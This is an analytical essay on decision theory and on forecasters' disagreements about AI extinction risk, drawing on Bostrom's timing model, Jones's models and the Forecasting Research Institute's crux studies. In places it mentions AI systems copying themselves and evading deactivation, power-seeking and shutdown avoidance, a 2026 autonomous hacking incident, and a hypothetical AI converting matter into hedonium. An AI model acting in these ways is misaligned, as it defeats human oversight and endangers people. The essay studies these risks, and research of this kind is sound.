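Suppose Karl can first find out, for free, whether the result falls within the 89% of cases where both options pay $1 million. If it doesn't, the gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth 1.65 to Karl, who would switch to the gamble. Karl can foresee this and would rather not know, because accepting the information amounts to taking the gamble from the start. By contrast, someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by accepting free information. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report Buchak's answer that free information may carry some risk of being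 misleading.

Mogensen mentions another response, which keeps the orthodox theory but counts feelings such as regret as part of the outcome. On this view, people with Allais's preferences have unusual values rather than an unusual rule for risk. The difference matters little to a funder, since experiments cannot settle a disagreement about values or about rules for risk.

### Many choices and a single catastrophe

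A more practical argument for expected value comes from repeated choices. Suppose a funder faces 1,000 independent choices between programs like A and B. Always choosing A does 1,000 units of good. Always choosing B does 2,000 on average, with only about a 3% chance of doing less than 1,000. Even Karl would choose B every time if he decided on all 1,000 at once, because under p² the whole series is worth about 1,650. A cautious funder with many unrelated gambles therefore has good reason to act much as expected value recommends.

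The argument fails when the gambles depend on the same fact. If all 1,000 versions of B work only if advanced AI would otherwise escape human control, they succeed or fail together. They then amount to a single 1% chance of 200,000 units. Karl values that chance at 20, compared with 1,000 for always choosing A.

AI safety grants involve both situations. Whether one technique works may have little to do with whether another does, so a funder can expect some successes to make up for failures. But if the danger is not real, none of the grants will avert a catastrophe, and if an extinction happens, later grants cannot make up for it.

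Buchak discusses a related result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that does not require repeated choices. If the rest of the world is uncertain enough, the option with the higher expected value can also have the better chance of reaching any given total of good. Even a risk-averse person who cares about that total should then choose it. This is most plausible for a small donor, whose gamble is tiny compared with everything else, and less plausible for decisions large enough to outweigh the background uncertainty, such as how all donors together should respond to the risk of extinction. The result also gives people who care only about the difference they make no reason to choose differently, because they leave the rest of the world out of the calculation.

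## Whose lives count and what AI's benefits are worth

Ruth and Priya agreed on the odds of the AI failure but funded different programs, because Priya gave less weight to people not yet born. Such differences can also lead two people who agree on every probability to disagree about whether to build advanced AI as soon as possible or delay it.

Suppose launching advanced AI now carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and ten years of safety work would cut that to 5%. A tenth of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the launch went well, AI would greatly lengthen the lives of everyone still alive.

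If the launch happens now, each person alive today has a 90% chance of reaching that longer life. If it happens in ten years, the average person has a 90% chance of living until then and a 95% chance of surviving the launch, or about 86% in all. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore launch now, but someone who cares equally about all future generations should wait, because waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%. There could be so many future people that the deaths during the delay would matter little in comparison.

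The first person holds a simple person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The second holds the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so it treats the absence of a possible happy person as a loss.

Safety research could not settle this disagreement even if it succeeded completely. If ten years of work removed the whole risk, people alive today would have a 90% chance whether AI were launched now or after the delay. Other facts could settle it. Both views would favor waiting if the risk of launching now were above 14.5%, and both would favor launching if there were more than about a 5% chance that something else would destroy humanity during the ten years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues more generally that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative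 to all the others, many of which advanced AI could reduce.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies this choice for people alive today. The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

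(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while safety work reduces the risk. By Bostrom's formula, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the acceptable risk is 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would save about as many people as ordinary deaths would cost.

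Bostrom runs the model for starting risks from 1% to 99% and for safety progress from nothing to 99% a year. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow. Fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to end the wait, and waiting usually has no benefit if there is no progress at all.

More elaborate versions change what a year of life is worth. The table gives the best delay Bostrom finds for each of four starting risks if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

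| Worth of a year of life | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Value falls by 3% for each year further in the future | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| As above, and each extra year adds a little less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

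These changes move the launch by a few years at most, but they matter more if safety work achieves nothing. With a 50% risk of death and no safety progress, people should launch immediately if all years count equally, but never if they discount later years by 3% a year. The discount reduces the value of a 1,400-year life expectancy to about 33 years and that of a 40-year one to about 18, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, which is too little to justify an even chance of death. If life after the launch would be twice as good, people should launch immediately despite the discount.

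Bostrom suggests moving quickly toward the ability to build superintelligence, then perhaps pausing before deploying it fully. This relies partly on the factual assumption that safety work will speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In the main scenarios, the risk then falls by about half in 16 months. In one scenario, the starting risk is 20%, the technology is ten years away, and people can speed up its development as much as they like. The best plan would then be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%.

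Another version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests, which dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Across eight scenarios, Bostrom finds that testing makes the average launch up to about two years earlier or later and always raises the expected value, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. The gains are small partly because the model assumes infrequent and fairly insensitive tests. Experiments therefore help people who have already decided whose lives count, but how much risk they should accept after seeing the results still depends on that decision.

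One of the factual inputs, a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die old, so deaths in the near term would be fewer. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Using that rate for m₀ lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

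A similar formula works for the total view, where m₀ is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and m₁ is zero if a successful launch removes that danger. If m₀ is 0.1%, the acceptable risk is 0.9%, and a risk that starts at 20% takes 29 years to fall that far. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also considers the choice from humanity's perspective. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

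### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations and the interests of digital minds for later work. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom took an impersonal perspective and argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. The 2026 paper makes no specific policy recommendation, and it lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development toward less scrupulous developers or becoming a permanent ban.

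Bostrom's paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. They think building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, though they seem to favor building it after a very long delay. Much of this dispute is factual, since Bostrom's model favors never launching if the risk is 99% and safety work makes no progress, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

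Other critics object to the values in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Habryka argued there that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more complex morality, and that it was worth working out what each component implies.

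Even a modest concern for future people can greatly lengthen the delay before superintelligence is launched. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the effect of people giving up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

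*Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commentary on the same forum, adds that the model ignores outcomes worse than extinction. The example it offers for a public debate is the permanent, total victory of one's political enemies. If a hasty launch made that outcome more likely, someone who fears it more than death would accept less risk than Bostrom's figures suggest.

### How much extinction risk wealth is worth

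AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In the first of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each of those years carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth in consumption,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Here the limit is a multiple of 10. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 per person, so the multiple is about 6.

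The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and consumption must grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, and people should stop using the AI after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5. The multiple is already above 5, so people should not use the AI at all.

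A γ of 2 has such a strong effect because it puts a ceiling on well-being. In Jones's model it makes the well-being of a year of life

7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption relative to today's American average. A year is worth 6 units now and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became.

In the second model, people decide once whether to use AI, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, with and without an increase in life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

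| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Extra years are not subject to the limit on how much money can improve a life, and they directly offset the years that might be lost to extinction.

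Some of these inputs are measurable. Economists can observe past growth and death rates, and can estimate the value of a year of life from how people trade money against small risks of death. But Jones describes the two yearly extinction risks as "completely made up" and chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The doubling of life expectancy is also an assumption. Behavior gives some evidence about γ at present incomes, but nobody has observed what people do when they are 55 times richer. Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether a government should judge the future of humanity by the preferences people show when buying insurance or choosing a job.

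Jones notes that the models leave out the option of delaying AI while safety work lowers the risk, which may be best. Tom Houlden's 2024 post *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends the analysis to pauses, and a 2025 correction found that pausing is best in some cases.

### Later lives and futures run by AI

People who agree that all generations count can still disagree about whether later lives count for less. A discount of 1% a year gives someone living 1,000 years from now less than 1/20,000 of the weight of someone alive today. This discount is separate from any doubt about whether the later person will exist, which is a matter of probability.

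Even a small annual discount on future benefits can change the decision from waiting to launching now. A ten-year delay discounts the good future by another ten years. If life before the launch counts for little compared with life after it, a discount rate above about 0.5% a year outweighs the benefit of a delay that raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%. Someone who counts every generation but discounts at 3% a year would therefore launch now, as would someone who counts only people alive today.

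Giving more weight to the future can make people more or less cautious, depending on how AI affects life expectancy. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI has no effect on life expectancy. If AI doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. It rises because people die later while births continue at the same rate, so more people are alive at any time, and the model counts all of them. But these figures compare using AI with never using it. If waiting would bring the same benefits later at a lower risk, the total view without a discount still favors waiting, as in the launch-or-wait example.

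These calculations treat human extinction as the loss of everything valuable. Some people think a future run by AI systems could be good if the systems had experiences worth having. Suppose such a future would follow extinction and be worth w times as much as a human one. Launching now is then worth 0.90 + 0.10w, and waiting is worth 0.95 + 0.05w. Waiting is better if w is below 1, but its advantage is only half a percentage point when w is 0.9. If w is above 1, launching now is better.

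Some moral theories do put w above 1. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure and suffering matter. If that theory were true, a superintelligent AI would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram. That would kill everyone, because human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the reachable universe becomes hedonium.

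Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI systems could be conscious. But two people who agreed that an AI civilization would be conscious and happy could still disagree about whether it would make up for human extinction. It would not on the simple person-affecting view, because everyone alive today would be dead.

### Arguing about values

People give reasons for their values, and other people can show that those reasons are weak or lead to unwelcome conclusions. Jones does this with γ by showing that if it is 1 or less, infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, which is consistent with many economists' focus on values above 1.

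Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested its values in a similar way. The simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the plan horrible, and that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only which risks raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery might be wrong for other reasons. Jones's models also treat the two kinds of risk as equivalent. Jones acknowledges that many people would not, which could justify more caution.

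Evidence can also undermine a reason for holding a value. Some people believe that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. This view would favor a longer delay before launching AI, because older people would gain less from it and younger people would risk losing years that matter more. Bostrom argues that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, much of which a successful launch could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This result makes it harder to say that old people see little value in more time, though it cannot prove that long lives are good.

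Both main views about future people have implications that many of their supporters dislike. On the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". The simple person-affecting view avoids it, but gives no reason against creating a person whose life would contain only pain. Philosophers have developed many intermediate views but have not agreed on one, so a funder with a deadline cannot count on the question being settled in time.

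Discussion can still narrow a disagreement. In the exchange on LessWrong, Habryka said that governments and most people care strongly about humanity's future, citing plans for storing nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on current citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Surveys and budgets can help show what people care about, but not whether they are right. Habryka accepted that governments do not care equally about present and future people, and guessed that the same was true of his own values. Bostrom did not defend the person-affecting view as the whole of morality. Both therefore gave some weight to future people and extra weight to those alive today, but they still disagreed about how much.

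## How much of the disagreement experiments could close

Researchers have estimated indirectly how much disagreement over AI risk would remain after experiments. They have asked people on opposite sides how future findings would change their minds, compared old forecasts with what happened, sorted the arguments people make in public, and separated disputes over how fast AI will improve from disputes over its effects.

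### Eight weeks of debate

The most direct attempt to find out is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). It followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

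Critics suggested that the tournament's participants had not argued for long enough or with the right people, so the institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants for a smaller, more intensive debate. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded the study. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common such gaps are.

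The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, during which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
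|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explained little of the small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them credited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The skeptics moved in both directions. The medians also don't show how much forecasts varied within each group. The most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group nearly agreed in the end, at 2% and 2.4%.

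Misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the gap, because by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one, that survival requires many things to go right.

Opponents in other fields do not always change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had worked on a joint project with an opponent. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. One scientist said that joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. The participants in the AI debate had no such studies to run and could only discuss questions that would not be answered for years.

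The journal Risk Analysis published a version of the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Koçak and colleagues cite that version to support their own findings.

### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what the catastrophe forecast would have to be if the answer was no.

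They scored each question in two ways. The first score, the value of information, measures how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a forecast p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. If c is the chance of a yes,

value of information = H(forecast now) − [c × H(forecast if yes) + (1 − c) × H(forecast if no)].

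Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all the uncertainty, so dividing the question's value by H(forecast now) expresses it as a share of the maximum.

In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks AI has a 35% chance of showing by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. This is a good crux by the study's standards, but learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty.

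Economists and decision theorists usually define the value of information differently, as the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer first. A question can score well in the study and still be worth nothing to a funder. For example, Ruth would learn a lot from a result that raised her estimate from 20% to 60%, but she would not act differently.

The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people on average. The score is negative if the disagreement would widen. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the scores for two participants, under the aliases Blake and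 Yael, whose result was the median among all pairs of opponents.

| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes from METR | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds of a yes gives a combined chance of 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that learning the answer would cut the expected gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or by about 5%. The 5% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, based on how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives 21.7 points, a fall of 1.0 instead of 1.2.

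Blake would hardly move whatever METR finds. A yes would drive the two further apart, while a no would bring them closer by reassuring Yael. A no is more likely, but whether the gap narrows on average depends on the probability given to a yes. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, since Yael cannot expect in advance to become less worried. At Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected narrowing therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about what METR will find.

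A score in percentage points can also understate the effect of a surprising result. After a yes, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, and the median concerned forecast would be 25%. The concerned forecast would then be 25 times the skeptical one, down from about 250 times. A funder who thinks in terms of expected value would see that as a large change. But it counts for very little in the average, because the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

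### Which questions would move people

Some version of the METR question was the best available for narrowing the disagreement between 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. No other question was best for more than seven pairs. Of the 37 questions, 15 would bring the median pair closer together, 15 would push it further apart, and seven would make no difference.

The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A yes would lower the median forecast among the concerned group to 6% and leave the median among skeptics unchanged. By the study's measure, learning the answer would increase disagreement by about 10%.

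That was also the most informative question resolving by 2030 for the concerned group, with a median value of 2.4% of the maximum. The skeptics' most informative question, at 1.2%, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Each group would learn most if its own side changed its mind. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would assume their peers had learned something new. If so, these cruxes are proxies for evidence nobody has yet identified, so they are of little use to a funder looking for an experiment.

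Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles on its own.

Arithmetic partly explains the low scores. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, so no question can be expected to move a typical skeptic far. The same reasoning applies to two people who disagree. According to the institute's summary, they would probably disagree less already if a single question were likely to remove much of their disagreement.

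Several answers together could do more, but the researchers did not ask participants how they would respond to combinations. If independent questions each closed 5.35% of the remaining disagreement, it would take 13 questions to halve the total. The researchers found only one question that strong. The next best closed 2.8% for the median pair, and many of the questions overlap. For example, if METR finds dangerous abilities, it is also more likely that AI writes and releases improved versions of itself.

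### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. It covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
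| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups disagree largely about timing, but the longer period explains only part of the agreement. The concerned group's final forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the skeptical group's. Adding the milder outcomes, with the same deadline, reduces the ratio to less than five. Extending the deadline to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.3. The median forecasts that AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 were still 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the skeptical group.

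The two groups do disagree about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would continue to need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. Evidence on all three points should build up over the coming decades, but much of it will come too late for a foundation that must commit its money now.

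Several skeptics considered their own low forecasts alarming. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The skeptics' median forecast for deaths on that scale by 2100 was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. By this skeptic's reasoning, most of that gap could remain after every experiment without affecting what anyone should do.

### Forecasts that have come due

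Researchers can also check whose earlier predictions came true. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the first results of the 2022 tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
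|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They are far from independent, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. But they are still evidence that the experts, who were also the more worried group, better judged how fast AI was improving.

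That advantage did not hold across the full set of questions, which included topics such as the cost of green hydrogen. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of long-term risks, including AI, so a funder cannot choose between worldviews by backing the people with the better record.

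The lack of correlation is weak evidence about AI in particular. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. A comparison restricted to AI might give a different result, but it would mostly measure how well people predicted the pace of AI progress rather than its dangers.

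### What people argue about in public

Koçak and colleagues studied podcasts to find the root disagreements behind opposed conclusions, using a method that needs no forecasts. They sort the claims in an argument into current facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and values. Two language models separately extract the claims from a summary of what a guest said, and a third model reconciles their answers. The table compares the root disagreements over existential risk with the guests' claims.

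| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests talked about current facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. Among them were Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled permanently. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a failure could be reversed.

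The method's main weakness is that people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues themselves found that speakers left out 42.5% of the value claims their arguments relied on. The first of the researchers' two defences is that the models infer the missing claims from what a speaker must believe for the argument to make sense.

This can recover a value that an argument needs, but not one that determines how much something matters. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that extinction is unacceptable and still differ over how much present benefit to give up for a slightly smaller chance of it. Neither needs to mention that tradeoff to argue about whether AI can be controlled. Human checks might not catch the omission either. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models,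 so they could not have noticed a value that the summaries left out.

The second defence is that few moral conflicts emerged in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate either, even though opponents had months to discover them. But the institute asked participants for probabilities, which a person's values should not affect. If it had asked them to divide a budget between AI safety and global health, differences like the one between Ruth and Priya would have been more likely to appear.

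### The pace of AI and its effects

In a debate about the economy, researchers have separated two sources of disagreement more precisely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with other groups. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Each economist estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario.

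Karger and colleagues then divided the total variance in the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts. The figures for economic growth in 2030 are:

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| How fast the economy will grow in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

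Almost all the disagreement among economists was about the effects of AI at a given level of ability. The same was true of every other outcome analyzed in this way. For the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about pace accounted for 0.2%.

The economists did disagree about how fast AI would progress. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. But they expected even rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes an overall growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. The middle half of the overall forecasts spanned a full point, from 2% to 3%.

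The method somewhat understates disagreement about pace because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of the two will happen as a dispute about effects. The economists' answers suggest this matters little, since raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60%, at the expense of moderate progress, lowers expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A more serious problem is that two economists may have imagined different AI abilities under the same scenario label. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because the economists' written reasons suggest they interpreted the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

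These results concern the economy, and the balance could be different for extinction. Someone who thinks only rapid progress is dangerous would change their forecast a great deal if they changed their mind about the pace. The 2023 study shows a partly similar pattern, since its two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming this century and disagreed about what would follow. But they also disagreed about how long it would then take AI to surpass people at everything.

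### Slow evidence, weak questions or fixed priors

The best question in the 2023 study may have closed only 5% of the gap because the important evidence will arrive after 2030, because the participants did not find the right questions, or because their priors are so firm that hardly any evidence would move them.

The study is evidence that priors are not completely fixed. The median skeptic named a finding that would raise their forecast tenfold, and the median concerned participant named one that would cut theirs by about three quarters. However, these are only participants' predictions about themselves, and some said that the answers to particular questions would not change their forecasts at all.

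Slow evidence is harder to tell from weak questions, because nearly all the questions had the same deadline. The exception asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. It was the most informative question for the concerned group, worth 8.9% of the maximum, which suggests that later evidence could be stronger. Yet the answer would widen the gap between the median pair. Ten participants thought such growth would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less, and four thought it would make no difference. More time will not help much if people continue to interpret the evidence in opposite ways.

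Weak questions were part of the problem. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being shut down. But the median member of each group would have ignored four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behavior, partly because participants thought the demonstrations would be easy to produce or doubted whoever would judge them. The METR question tested a closely related idea and did better than any other.

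The other studies rule out less. In the tournament, the first few years of resolved forecasts did not show whose view of long-term risk to trust. The results cannot show whether anyone's priors are fixed, because they compare accuracy with risk forecasts that people made in 2022. Given Koçak and colleagues' results, ignorance of current facts is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, at least among guests on one podcast. But their categories do not separate disputed causal claims that could be tested from those that rest on a prior. The survey of economists suggests that tests of what AI can do would do little to resolve their debate, and that evidence about its effects would be more useful.

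Weak questions and slow evidence explain these findings better than completely fixed priors do. The 5% is for the best single question that 22 people could find in eight weeks. A large program of experiments might close more of the disagreement, but nobody has estimated the upper limit.

### The leading cruxes in 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face bears more directly on the METR question than any other event that year. It does not by itself establish all three abilities that a yes answer requires, and METR could examine only part of the episode.

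The break-in comes closer to another of the study's questions, whether a developer will try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after it seeks power. Autonomous hacking is on the list of behavior that counts. Commentators who say the agents were following instructions could deny that the hacking was autonomous, so the two sides might not agree on the answer. If they agreed that the answer was yes, the median forecast would be 0.2% among skeptics and 30% among the concerned group.

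The question about five alignment researchers is open until 2030. One of them is Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a yes would probably have to come from three of the other four.

Fast progress in mathematics has done less to settle the dispute than one might expect. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened years before either date. In the 2023 study, however, assuming that AI would solve novel mathematical problems did not change either group's median risk forecast from where it stood at the end of the debate, which was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptical group.

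Economic growth is no more helpful for resolving the disagreement. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030, well short of the 4% in the study's question, and neither answer to that question would have changed the median participant's view on either side.

Karger and colleagues also compared their survey with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answered similar questions in February 2026. The panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

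## Why some hedging outlasts the experiments

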